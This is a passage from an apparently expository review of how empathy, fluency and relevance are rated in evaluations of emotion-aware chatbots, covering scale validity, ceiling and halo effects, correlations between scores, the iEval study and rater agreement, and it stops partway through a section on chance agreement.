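A score has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. A reading test in tiny print would have poor construct validity, because it would partly measure eyesight. An empathy score has a similar problem if it mostly reflects politeness, cheerfulness or reply length. Researchers have no true empathy score to check against, so they look for indirect evidence.

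One kind of evidence is whether supposedly different questions get different answers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, the experts' answers to eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions overlapped heavily. The study measured this with the variance inflation factor, which depends on how well the other questions predict the answers to one question:

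VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one question's answers that the other eight explain. The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), was above 10 for eight of the nine questions, so the other questions explained more than 90% of the variation in each of those eight. Raters apparently did not distinguish much between feeling "validated" and feeling "affirmed". Nine questions can therefore provide only two or three distinct pieces of information, even if they look like a detailed measurement.

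A score can also mislead if it measures something a chatbot cannot do. Raamkumar and Loh had the language model GPT-3.5 judge whether replies showed five kinds of empathetic behaviour. One was mirroring, which they define as unconsciously imitating another person's facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. GPT-3.5 judged that 94.08% of the replies from the further-trained Vicuna showed mirroring, although Vicuna is a text-only program with no face, body or voice. GPT-3.5 must have been detecting something else, probably wording that matched the user's mood.

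Developers of validated scales carry out such checks before others use the scales. The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale is the best known in medicine and is unrelated to the chatbot study of the same name. Patients use it to rate a clinician on ten behaviours, such as letting them tell their story, fully understanding their concerns and taking an interest in them as a whole person.

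The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, or PETS, does a similar job for machines. Schmidmaier and colleagues developed it using factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and confirmed the grouping with 396 further participants. They tested the questions on 22 scenarios with opposing levels of empathy to check that the scale could tell them apart. The final scale has ten questions in two groups, "Emotional Responsiveness" and "Understanding and Trust".

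The name of the second group shows a limit of factor analysis, which groups questions by how people answer them, whatever the questions mean. People who feel that a system understands them evidently also tend to trust it, but trust is not part of the usual definitions of empathy. People can also trust a tool that has no empathy, such as a calculator.

A scale validated in one population may not be valid in another. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) provides a tested Chinese version of PETS and reports cultural differences in how people scored systems that lacked empathic behaviour, but not in how they scored systems that showed it. Comparing scores across countries may therefore be safer for systems that behave empathically than for those that don't.

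CARE and PETS are designed for people rating a clinician or system they have dealt with themselves. In most chatbot studies, the raters read a stranger's conversation, so researchers could not use either scale unchanged. But even research on patient care rarely uses them. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review that pools earlier studies, found that all but one of its fifteen studies used unvalidated or custom measures of empathy, and the exception used CARE. Eleven used a single question, eight of them on a scale from 1 to 5.

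### Is one question enough?

Lahnala and colleagues argue against rating empathy with a single item. Of the 48 language-technology papers they classified, 30 evaluated empathy with a single label or rating. Of those 30, 19 described only the emotional side of empathy and 8 gave no clear description. Only 8 of the 48 papers used several items that covered both the emotional and the cognitive side.

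Lahnala and colleagues mainly object that, without a definition of empathy, nobody knows what the score measures or whether two studies investigated the same thing. Some papers did define empathy carefully, as having several dimensions, but then evaluated only the emotional part. Lahnala and colleagues recommend borrowing measures from psychology, but warn that psychology has validity problems of its own.

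A single question about empathy also prevents researchers from checking whether raters' answers are consistent across several questions about the same concept. If half the raters take "empathy" to mean warmth and the other half take it to mean insight, the average could still be an ordinary-looking 3.4.

The best argument for a single empathy question is that it requires fewer answers and may be good enough for ranking systems that differ widely. A study with five systems, 100 contexts and three raters per reply collects 1,500 answers to one question, while the nine Perceived Empathy questions would require 13,500. If researchers instead used those 13,500 answers to ask one question about nine times as many replies, the standard error would fall to a third. Asking one question saves less than a ninefold difference in rater time, since a rater has to read each reply only once however many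 questions follow. But a modest budget is probably better spent on more replies than on separate questions about near-synonyms such as "validated" and "affirmed".

Large differences should also survive a change in the question's wording. The Reddit-trained generator in the study by Rashkin and colleagues answered a story about a gun at the door by suggesting that it might be a joke. That is a bad reply under every definition above, and probably no sensible question would put this generator ahead of the human listeners. But in the study by KEMP's developers, KEMP led the earlier system EmpDG by only 3.49 to 3.45, and a slightly different question could easily have put EmpDG ahead.

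A test in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives the defence some direct support. A model first used a detailed nine-part rubric to score 50 conversations between language models and simulated users in need of support. Four other language models, which were not shown the rubric, then gave each conversation one overall empathy score from 1 to 10. The average of their scores had a rank correlation of 0.748 with the average rubric score, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order.

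That is a fairly strong relationship, but it depended on averaging across the judges. The four models' individual correlations with the rubric ranged from 0.474 to 0.726, so a study that relied on one judge could have produced a noticeably different ranking. The judges were all language models and may share preferences that human raters lack.

The single item is therefore a reasonable way to separate weak systems from good ones, provided the paper prints the exact wording, but a poor way to rank systems that are close together or decide what to improve. For chatbots that already write warmly, Lend an Ear seems the most useful replacement, because its questions about faults can still separate replies that all sound kind. Experts also agree with each other more on narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains advice, than on whether it demonstrates understanding.

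### Words on a page

Raters of chatbot replies score the text, and users who fill in PETS report their impression of a system's behaviour. None of these instruments measures an inner state. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* explicitly leaves aside empathy as a trait, the ability to understand another person's emotions, and considers only how words might make someone feel understood.

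In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. Personal feedback from a language model improved their messages. A listener who cares a great deal can therefore get a low empathy score, while a program or a person who has learned what to write can get a high one.

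A change in presentation alone can raise the score. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants used chatbots that displayed emotionally supportive "thinking", thinking that emphasised expertise, or no thinking. The average PETS score was 55.61 out of 100 with the supportive thinking and 45.81 with no thinking. The scale worked as intended, because participants did feel more empathy from the first chatbot, but the result does not show that this chatbot understood them any better.

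Raters who work from text also miss part of what the speaker communicates. In *E-THER*, Tahir, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 people in sessions with a clinical psychologist and compared the clients' words with their facial expressions. The two did not match in 161 of 789 exchanges, about one in five. Some clients looked more distressed than they said they were, and others looked happy while talking about something sad. Such mismatches may be less common in everyday chat than in therapy. When they occur, a rater with only the transcript will probably take the client's words at face value and give a high score to a reply that does the same.

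## What the fluency and coherence scores ask

A fluency score rates the language of a reply, while a relevance or coherence score rates how well the reply fits the conversation. Researchers have worded these criteria in many ways, even though both sound easier to define than empathy.

### Understandable, grammatical or human

Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, surveyed 105 chatbot papers from 2016 to 2020 and found that they used more than 27 criteria. Fluency was the most common after overall quality, with 34 papers scoring it. Nearly half of those fluency scores actually measured grammar or naturalness.

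Rashkin and colleagues asked raters whether they could understand the reply and whether its language seemed accurate. Raters in several other papers in the survey judged only grammar, and raters in one judged how likely the reply was to have come from a human.

The same reply can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. *E-CORE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a system that models which emotions tend to occur together, and prints sample replies from it and its rivals. In one conversation, the speaker had found a childhood security blanket. KEMP replied, "I am glad you are able to get it fixed." The sentence is clear and grammatical, but a person would be unlikely to say it, because nothing was broken. The human listener wrote, "Awww I bet that brought back memories", which sounds human, though a rater might take off a point for punctuation. In another conversation, MIME's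 reply, "That is terrified for you", is ungrammatical, but a rater can guess what it means.

Fu and colleagues told their raters what each score meant. A 5 was for a reply that was human-like, grammatically correct, fluent and very easy to understand. A 3 was for a reply with a few grammar errors that did not get in the way of understanding, and a 1 was for a reply that had many errors and was difficult to understand. Raters chose 2 or 4 when they hesitated between the neighbouring scores.

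Descriptions like these give raters a shared idea of what a 3 means. But the term "human-like" appears only in the description of the top score, so KEMP's reply about the blanket has no obvious place on the scale. It has no grammar errors, so it belongs above 3, but a human wouldn't say it, so it can't be a 5.

Annotators in *Mitigating Unhelpfulness in Emotional Support Conversations with Multifaceted AI Feedback* (2024) could also mark a reply down for inappropriate repetition. *Socio-Emotional Response Generation* (2024) counted formatting problems and capitalisation errors against fluency, so a warm message typed in lower case, as many people type to their friends, could lose points.

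Liang and Li recommend dropping the word "fluency". In dictionaries and language teaching, it means a speaker's ability to express things with ease, and occasional mistakes are acceptable. A rater who sees a single reply cannot judge ease, and chatbot researchers have mostly turned fluency into a check for mistakes. Liang and Li would ask separately about readability (is the reply easy to understand?) and naturalness (could a human have written it?), and have software check grammar. Separate scores would solve the problem of the blanket reply, which could score 5 on readability and 1 on naturalness.

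### The fluency ceiling

In the main comparison by Rashkin and colleagues, one of the 16 systems came first on all three questions and another came last on all three.

| Question | Weakest system | Strongest system | Human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.31 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| Relevance | 2.21 | 3.98 | 4.55 |
| Fluency | 3.89 | 4.65 | 4.68 |

The weakest system, the generator trained only on Reddit, still scored 3.89 for fluency because its replies were mostly decent English. Fluency scores for all 16 systems fell within a 0.76-point range, less than half the range of the empathy scores.

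When most ratings are at the top of the scale, a better system has little room to score higher, so real differences look smaller in the scores. This is called a ceiling effect. Suppose raters give a 5 to every reply without a language slip and a 4 to every reply with one. A system that slips in one reply out of ten averages 4.90, and a system that slips half as often averages 4.95. A study would need about 430 ratings of each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Most studies in this field collect between 100 and 300.

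Scores near the ceiling also make it easy for a system to match humans. The strongest system scored 4.65 for fluency and the human reply scored 4.68, a gap of only a third of its standard error. But this system retrieves replies instead of writing them, so its score doesn't measure how well it can write English. On relevance it scored 0.57 below the human reply, a gap of more than four times its standard error. The empathy gap could be due to chance, so relevance was the only one of the three questions on which raters clearly rated the human reply higher.

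When two replies would both get the top score, direct comparison still lets a rater prefer one. It doesn't help when raters see no difference. In Wang and colleagues' A/B test of fluency, raters preferred SEEK to MIME in 28.6% of judgements, preferred MIME in 25.9% and called a tie in 45.5%.

Fluency scores can also cluster well below the top of the scale. Wang et al. and Fu et al. both used the standard design of 100 dialogues and three raters, and they tested five of the same systems. One of these systems, CEM, uses a language model's commonsense inferences about the speaker's last message.

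| System | Fluency, Wang and colleagues | Fluency, Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 3.07 | 3.86 |
| MIME | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| KEMP | 2.80 | 3.88 |
| EmpDG | 2.76 | 3.79 |
| CEM | 2.75 | 3.92 |

CEM came last in one study and first in the other. Wang and colleagues asked raters only how grammatical the reply was, which may have made them stricter, and the two teams may have trained their copies of the systems differently. But the order more likely changed because the systems write about equally well. All five are small networks that learned English from the same short chats, and only 0.13 points separate them in the second study.

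### Does fluency still separate language models?

*Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence. In its method, CoCT, a model writes a tag, such as an emotion or a conversational strategy, before each sentence of its reply. Four annotators scored the replies on seven questions. The conversations came from EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, a collection of emotional-support chats.

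Without any special prompting, Llama 3 scored 2.95 for fluency with 8 billion parameters and 3.05 with 70 billion. GPT-4o scored 3.56, or 3.85 with CoCT. The human replies in the dataset scored 3.51. The scores are not bunched at the top of the scale, and the larger models did better.

Fluency had the narrowest range of the seven questions, 0.90 points compared with 1.70 for effectiveness. It also barely changed with prompting. The small Llama model scored between 3.08 and 3.10 for fluency under all four special prompting methods, while its effectiveness scores ranged from 2.67 to 3.20. Many of the published averages are exact ninths, elevenths or twelfths, which suggests that each averages only about ten scores. With so few scores, a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

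Poor grammar is also unlikely to explain a score of 2.95. Llama 3 rarely makes grammatical errors in English, and nobody would rank its writing below that of the 2019 Reddit generator, which other raters gave 3.89. Gu and colleagues' annotators were probably marking down replies that sounded stiff or unlike a person, so their scores are closer to a measure of naturalness.

The older pattern also appears when a language model does the scoring. *AV-EmoDialog* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a chatbot that responds to the user's face and voice as well as their words. GPT-4 rated it and three other systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Fluency scores ranged from 3.83 to 4.64, and three of the four were within 0.32 of each other. No system scored above 2.06 for empathy.

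Some researchers no longer ask about fluency. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) rates whole conversations with language models on ten dimensions, including relevance, logicality, emotionality and safety, but not fluency. Leaving it out seems reasonable. A fluency score can still expose a very small model or a faulty speech system, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and asking whether today's much stronger models write correct English would probably separate them even less.

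### On topic, in sequence and consistent

Relevance usually means being on topic. Liang and Li define it as the connection between a reply and its context. A reply can be loosely on topic without following from what the other person has just said. In Liang and Li's example of a rating task, two people discuss the snow, agree to take a walk and set off. One then points out a snowman, and the reply to be rated is "Sounds good!" That would have suited the invitation to walk, several turns earlier, but is an odd response to a snowman.

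Consistency is a separate requirement that a reply agree with what the rater already knows, including common sense and everything said so far. Liang and Li found that half of the "coherence" scores in their survey were really about relevance, consistency or continuing the conversation. They also distinguish local coherence, which they treat as relevance, from global coherence, the logical order of a whole dialogue, which a rater cannot assess from a single reply.

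In their study of SEEK, Wang and colleagues report a "coherence" score, but they asked raters how relevant the response was to the context. SEEK's 2.91 for coherence is therefore a relevance score, and it measures much the same thing as the relevance scores in the studies of MoEL and KEMP. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction* (2023), by contrast, coherence meant that the content was well structured, logical and meaningful, and a separate question covered whether the reply was appropriate in its context. A sensible, orderly reply about the wrong subject could score 5 for coherence in that study and 1 in Wang and colleagues'.

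A relevance question can miss errors like the one in this invented conversation. A user mentions that her mother died in the spring. Two messages later, she says she is dreading Christmas because she has to cook for the whole family on her own. The chatbot replies, "That sounds exhausting! Could your mum help with the cooking this year?"

The reply is in perfect English, so it would get a 5 for fluency if raters were asked about grammar or understanding. It is about the Christmas cooking and responds to her last message, so it would also do well on SEEK's coherence question. It would probably get a 4 or 5 on Fu and colleagues' relevance scale too, which runs from "completely unrelated" to "perfectly related" to the context. Raters are sure to catch the mistake only if they are asked about consistency, because they then have to go back to the earlier message.

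Raters might mark this reply down on the relevance question used by Rashkin and colleagues, because that question covers appropriateness as well as topic. But the reply is on-topic and badly inappropriate, and the rater has to give a single score for both. Two careful raters who agree about everything in the reply could still give it a 2 and a 4.

Real systems make similar mistakes. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the speaker says she has many health problems and her husband is always there for her. CEM replied, "That is good. I hope he gets better." The reply stays on the topics of illness and her husband, but it wrongly implies that he is the one who is ill.

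In most published ratings, the conversations are so short that raters have little chance to see a chatbot contradict an earlier turn. When a system replies to the opening message in EmpatheticDialogues, it has no earlier turn to contradict. Tang and colleagues' test conversations had 2 to 10 turns, and five researchers scored relevance and logicality separately. A high relevance score with a low logicality score could indicate a chatbot that stays on topic but loses track of the facts.

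Park and colleagues asked ten people for a single ranking of the four systems based on relevance, coherence, contextual appropriateness, emotional coherence and engagement. The raters put AV-EmoDialog first 42% of the time, but the ranking cannot show which of the five criteria led them to do so.

### Human ratings on DailyDialog

DailyDialog's longer conversations would suit questions about consistency, but people have rarely rated emotion-aware chatbots on them. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all existing methods for empathetic dialogue were evaluated on EmpatheticDialogues. This is probably because little of DailyDialog is emotional, so raters would mostly be judging empathy in routine exchanges, such as those with shop assistants and travel agents.

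Researchers who ran such systems on DailyDialog used automatic measures instead of raters. Rashkin and colleagues tested how often a retrieval model could pick the actual next reply out of 100 candidates. Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues raised the success rate by 12 to 14 percentage points on that dataset and by 5 to 7 points on DailyDialog, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on Reddit conversations. The training evidently carried over to everyday dialogue, but a model can get better at picking the original reply without people rating its choices as more empathetic.

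Gu and colleagues also had people rate replies only on the two emotional datasets. For DailyDialog they compared the models' replies with the gold response by three measures of overlap:

- BLEU-2, based on shared words and word pairs
- ROUGE-L, based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order
- CIDEr, based on the similarity of phrases of one to four words

With CoCT, GPT-4o's BLEU-2 score on DailyDialog rose from 4.25 to 4.60 and its CIDEr score from 6.09 to 8.73. Gu and colleagues take such gains as a sign that CoCT brings replies closer to the style of the original ones, which in DailyDialog is the style of language-teaching material. The measures can also score a good reply low because its wording differs from the original. If the original reply to news of a promotion is "Congratulations!", then "Well done, you earned it" shares no words with it and scores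 zero on all three measures.

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction*, three annotators with at least a master's degree in computer science rated replies to DailyDialog conversations from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and coherence. The researchers averaged the two scores and used the result to check an automatic metric against human judgement. They did not test an emotion-aware chatbot.

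*Socio-Emotional Response Generation* uses a rating form that would fit DailyDialog better than the usual empathy question. Its judges first tagged each reply with DailyDialog's labels for speakers' intentions, such as informing or asking a question. They then scored the reply's fluency, whether it made sense, and whether its style matched the context. They rated emotion on two separate items, whether the reply expressed any and whether its tone suited the conversation. A polite, neutral answer to a customer could then score low on the first item and get full marks on the second, which is the right result for most of DailyDialog.

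## When the three scores move together and when they part

Systems that score well on empathy usually score well on relevance and fluency too, so the three scores in a results table can be closer to one finding than three. What the agreement means depends on its cause.

### How closely the averages agree

Across the 16 systems in Rashkin and colleagues' main comparison, average empathy correlates at 0.97 with average relevance and 0.92 with average fluency. A correlation of 1 would put the systems on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Rashkin and colleagues published the averages but not the correlations, which are calculated here.

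A single extreme system can produce a high correlation, and the generator trained only on Reddit scores far below the rest on all three questions. Without it, the correlation between empathy and relevance is still 0.97, but the correlation between empathy and fluency falls to 0.85. The other rows of this table show the same calculation for two later studies.

| Study | Systems | Empathy and relevance | Empathy and fluency | Range of fluency scores |
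|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | 16 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Rashkin and colleagues, without the weakest system | 15 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Dual-Emp study | 8 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| KEMP study | 6 | 0.95 | −0.29 | 0.04 |

Empathy and relevance rise together in every study. Fluency rises with them only where the systems differ in fluency. In the KEMP study by Li, Li and colleagues, all six systems scored between 3.63 and 3.67 for fluency, so the −0.29 correlation is mostly noise.

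Scores on different criteria agree much less for individual texts than for system averages. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human scores on different criteria across several text-generation tasks and finds most correlations below 0.5. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable people found dialogue replies. Averaging a hundred ratings evens out most of the quirks of particular raters and replies, leaving the differences between systems.

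Still, judging by the averages, Rashkin and colleagues' raters may have linked empathy and relevance reply by reply. Chance errors normally weaken a correlation. If the two questions measured exactly the same quality and their errors were independent, the published standard errors would imply a correlation of about 0.92, or 0.86 without the weakest system. The actual figure of 0.97 is higher than both, so the errors were probably shared. The same worker gave a reply all three scores, so a reply that happened to get a low mark for empathy probably got a low one for relevance too. With only 16 systems, this evidence is suggestive at best.

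### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the correlation is that a model with more parameters and more training text writes better English, keeps better track of the conversation and picks up more of what the user is feeling. The three questions would then measure different abilities with a common cause. In that case, the correlation should remain when different people answer each question, and it should shrink among systems of similar size and training.

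A halo effect would also produce the correlation. A rater who likes a reply's warmth may score its relevance and fluency generously without considering either. If this is the cause, the scores should correlate less when a different person answers each question.

Good work is often good in several ways at once, so a high correlation between scores does not prove a halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 language models that graded student essays on several criteria. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion, then subtracted the estimate from the actual score. The remainders for different criteria still rose and fell together, and asking the language models about each criterion in a separate request halved the effect. It is still unclear whether the models show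 a larger halo than trained human graders, because two comparisons gave opposite answers.

Another test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the score moves. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models judged the quality of business models. Adding a line to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed the business model shifted the judgements by 12 to 13 percentage points, with an unknown name as the control. Researchers could similarly add spelling mistakes to a chatbot's reply without changing its meaning and see whether the empathy score falls.

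The remaining explanation is that empathy depends on relevance. A reply about the wrong subject cannot show that the listener understood the speaker, so a careful rater should mark it down for both empathy and relevance. This link would be part of what empathy is, and no change to the rating procedure would remove it. Relevance does not depend on empathy in the same way, since a relevant reply can still be cold.

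### One warm reply and one cold one

Suppose a user writes that her dog went in for surgery this morning, the vet still hasn't called, and she can't concentrate. One chatbot replies, "That sounds so painful, and I'm really sorry. Breakups are awful, but you deserve someone who treats you well." Another replies, "Vets usually call once the animal is awake. Ring the clinic if you've heard nothing by four."

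Using Rashkin and colleagues' questions, a rater might score these invented replies as follows.

| Reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, about a breakup | 1 or 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Practical, about the vet | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The warm reply scores lower on empathy because she is anxious, not heartbroken, and the chatbot has understood neither the feeling nor its cause. KEMP's raters, who judged only whether the emotion was appropriate, might give it a 3, because sympathy is close to what she needs. Empathy should therefore depend less on relevance under KEMP's definition, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.95 in that study. This may be a sign of a halo effect, though the correlation comes from only six systems.

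If relevance sets a limit on empathy, average empathy should rarely be higher than average relevance. Rashkin and colleagues, the Dual-Emp and KEMP studies, and the study of Emily by Wang, Cai and colleagues give 34 pairs of these averages, including those for human replies. Empathy is higher in two pairs, by 0.05 and 0.10. This is only weak support for the explanation, because raters may simply score relevance more generously.

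### iEval: the same person chats, scores and ranks

These correlations cannot show how much each quality matters to someone using the chatbot. In *iEval*, Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu (2022) had 240 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk talk to each of four chatbots twice, once about a positive situation and once about a negative one, for a total of 1,920 conversations.

Svikhnushina and colleagues chose 480 situations from the EmpatheticDialogues test set, each with a moderately long description and a clearly emotional opening message. The worker saw an emotion word and the description, imagined being in that situation, and talked about it with the chatbot. The researchers supplied the opening message, and the chatbot replied three times. The researchers varied the order of the chatbots between workers and identified each chatbot only by colour.

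After each conversation, the worker scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and whether its replies made sense. The worker then sorted the chatbots into "Bad", "Okay" and "Good", and could put more than one in each category.

| Chatbot | Parameters | Training before EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Blender | about 90 million | about 1.5 billion Reddit comments |
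| MEED, which models listeners' intentions, such as asking a question | about 40 million | about 1 million dialogues from film and TV subtitles |
| Plain, a basic Transformer | about 40 million | the same subtitles |
| MIME | about 18 million | none |

Blender came first by a clear margin and MIME last. MIME's first replies were reasonable, but the conversations soon became incoherent. One worker told it about meeting a female friend after 20 years, and its third reply was "what did he do?" Another, alone at night and frightened by noises, eventually got the reply "i am sure that you are a good feeling."

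Svikhnushina and colleagues then used a regression to predict a chatbot's category from its five scores. A larger coefficient for a score means that a one-point difference in that score goes with a larger difference in ranking when the other four scores are equal.

| Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Making sense | 1.01 |
| Empathy | 0.35 |
| Repetitiveness | −0.32 |
| Politeness | 0.21 |
| Likability | 0.18 |

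If the regression used the usual logistic form and the raw scores, an extra point for making sense multiplies the odds of a higher category by about 2.7, compared with about 1.4 for an extra point for empathy.

The 0.35 for empathy compares chatbots that made equal sense to the worker, so it doesn't show that users care three times as much about sense as about empathy. A chatbot that talks nonsense also fails to show understanding, and the regression attributes most of that shared failure to whichever score predicts the ranking better. If empathy depends on making sense, the 1.01 for sense includes part of empathy's importance.

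Svikhnushina and colleagues caution that their ranking may partly measure language ability, because the larger models ranked higher. They suggest comparing Blender before and after its training on EmpatheticDialogues, which would keep model size constant.

Rashkin and colleagues compared a generator before and after an hour's training on EmpatheticDialogues. Its empathy score rose by 0.94, its relevance score by 1.12 and its fluency score by 0.41. The generator had 85.1 million parameters both times, so its size cannot explain these gains. But the comparison does not isolate empathy, because the same training also taught the model to stay on topic.

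### Good news and bad news

MEED and Plain are the same size and were trained on the same data, but workers ranked MEED significantly higher in positive conversations and Plain significantly higher in negative ones.

The example conversations suggest why. In one, a worker was looking forward to a new cookery book. MEED's replies included a question about the dish and a comment that the casserole sounded delicious. Plain's three replies all started with "That sounds like a good idea." The worker rated MEED "Okay" and Plain "Bad".

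Another worker was terrified because people were shooting near the house. MEED asked, "What kind of guns?" The worker said that they didn't know and were upset, but MEED asked about the kind of gun again. The worker replied, "What does that matter?" and ranked MEED "Bad". Plain said twice that it had no guns and didn't like them, and the worker ranked it "Okay".

MEED asked an average of 1.89 questions in negative conversations and Plain asked 1.68, while both asked 1.78 in positive ones. Repetitiveness also hurt the ranking of these two chatbots slightly less in negative conversations (a correlation of −0.42 with the ranking) than in positive ones (−0.51). Svikhnushina and colleagues suggest that people sharing good news enjoy a lively partner and forgive an odd question, but that people in distress prefer a dull, safe reply to one that diverts attention from their feelings. They did not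 test this directly, and Plain's remarks about guns were not very attentive.

Blender was also weaker in negative conversations, and Svikhnushina and colleagues suspect this is because it tends to talk about itself. When a worker was upset about failing a maths test by one percentage point, Blender said it was thinking of going back to school. But in the 25 positive and 25 negative Blender conversations they annotated, its third reply was at least partly about itself in 14 of the positive ones and 10 of the negative ones. The habit was at least as common in the conversations that workers liked better, so it can explain the drop only if people mind it more when they are upset.

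Averaging ratings across good and bad news can hide a difference between systems. MEED and Plain could have similar overall scores, although workers clearly preferred one for good news and the other for bad news.

### Cases where the scores part

In the Emily study, Emily and Blender had almost equal empathy scores, but Emily scored higher on relevance (4.23 to 3.99) and Blender scored higher on fluency (4.84 to 4.72). Blender also scored higher on fluency than the human replies, which Wang, Cai and colleagues attributed to the texting-style English in the dataset. They reported no standard errors. If their ratings varied as much as those in Rashkin and colleagues' study, the relevance gap of 0.24 would be about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it.

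Fluency can rise without the other two scores. When Rashkin and colleagues put a predicted emotion label in front of their generator's input, fluency rose from 4.30 to 4.36, while empathy fell from 3.25 to 3.16 and relevance from 3.33 to 3.19. A predicted topic label raised fluency to 4.41 and lowered empathy to 3.09. They tested one, three and five labels of each kind, and fluency rose in all six versions while empathy fell in four.

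Each of these differences is small enough to be chance, and all six versions share one baseline, which may have had an unlucky fluency score. Still, one reply from the version with a topic label shows how the scores can diverge. It answered the message about a gun at the door with "I'm glad to hear that," which is perfect English but does not fit the message.

Relevance and empathy scores diverged more consistently in some of Rashkin and colleagues' additional experiments. The table shows how fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues changed their retrieval systems' scores.

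| Network | Source of stored replies | Change in empathy | Change in relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | EmpatheticDialogues | +0.31 | +0.21 |
| BERT | EmpatheticDialogues | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| Transformer | Reddit | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| Transformer | Reddit and EmpatheticDialogues | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| BERT | Reddit | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| BERT | Reddit and EmpatheticDialogues | −0.03 | +0.28 |

Each change has a standard error of about 0.17, so no single row is strong evidence. But in all four rows with Reddit replies, relevance did better than empathy, by 0.09 to 0.31. Fine-tuning may have taught the networks to pick replies that fit the subject of a message more closely, though the Reddit replies they picked were often unsympathetic. A halo effect alone would not produce this pattern, because raters evidently noticed when a reply suited the topic but not the feeling.

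Raters also distinguish between the questions in direct comparisons. In the A/B test of SEEK and MIME by Wang, Li and colleagues, raters called a tie in 58.6% of judgements on coherence but only 46.4% on empathy. If the same raters answered both questions about each pair, then at least 12% of the time they saw a difference in empathy but none in coherence.

### Reading a score that rises alone

If only the fluency score rises, a reader can infer that the English is cleaner or more natural, but cannot infer anything about empathy. The replies may also have become more generic, since stock phrases are rarely ungrammatical.

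If only relevance rises, the system is probably better at following the subject. The relevant but cold reply about the vet shows what this can look like.

A rise in empathy alone is the most informative pattern for an emotion-aware chatbot, because a general improvement or a strong halo effect would have raised the other scores too. *Constructing Emotion Consensus and Utilizing Unpaired Data for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* includes a near example. A stripped-down version of Dual-Emp scored 3.57 on empathy against MIME's 3.40, while its relevance was 0.02 lower and its fluency 0.08 higher. Even when only empathy rises, the system may just have added warmer phrases, so a reader should check which definition of empathy the raters used and whether chance could explain the gain.

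If all three scores rise, the most likely explanation is that the system is better overall, and the empathy score adds little information beyond the other two. To show that a new emotion component caused the improvement, a paper needs to compare the same model with and without that component, and preferably show that empathy rose more than relevance.

Existing studies have used parts of a design that could separate the three explanations. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a challenge in which workers judged how natural a text sounded without seeing the information it was supposed to convey, and rated its overall quality separately. The organisers did this to keep the correlation between the two ratings low. A chatbot study could similarly have raters judge a reply's fluency without seeing its context.

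*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) separates the questions further. In its method, ABC-Eval, raters mark whether each chatbot turn shows a particular behaviour, with empathy and lack of empathy in one task and irrelevance in another. The study also collected ordinary 1-to-5 ratings, either on all eight questions together for a whole dialogue or on one question per task for single turns. Comparing these two sets would not isolate a halo effect, because the unit being rated changed along with the number of questions.

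A cleaner experiment would use eight replies to each of 60 contexts, covering every combination of relevant or irrelevant, warm or cold, and correctly spelled or misspelled. One group of raters would answer all three questions about each reply, and three other groups would answer one question each. With three raters per question for each reply in both setups, this would take 8,640 answers, about two-thirds as many as Rashkin and colleagues collected.

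If misspellings lowered the empathy score only when raters also answered the fluency question, the natural explanation would be a halo effect. If warm but irrelevant replies got low empathy scores even from raters who answered nothing else, empathy scores would depend on relevance. The experiment should also include replies from real systems. If the systems' average scores still rose together when separate groups answered each question, and the deliberately written replies showed neither effect, the explanation would be that the systems differ in general ability. Misspelled replies might also get lower empathy scores from people who answered only that question, perhaps because carelessness looks like indifference. The experiment could not show whether that was a halo effect or a fair judgement.

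## Who does the rating, and how far raters agree

Researchers have asked crowdworkers, graduate students, communication professors, chatbot users and other language models to score empathy. These groups often give the same reply different scores, and so do members of the same group. Reported agreement figures range from about 0.05, barely better than chance, to more than 0.6.

### Agreement beyond chance

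Raters agree on some replies by chance, so the raw percentage of agreement overstates how consistent their judgments are. Suppose two raters sort 20 replies into "good" and "poor". They call the same 14 replies good and the same 2 poor, and they disagree on the other 4, of which each rater calls 2 good. They agree on 80% of the replies, but each rater called 16 of the 20 good. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "good" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "poor" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% of the replies on average.

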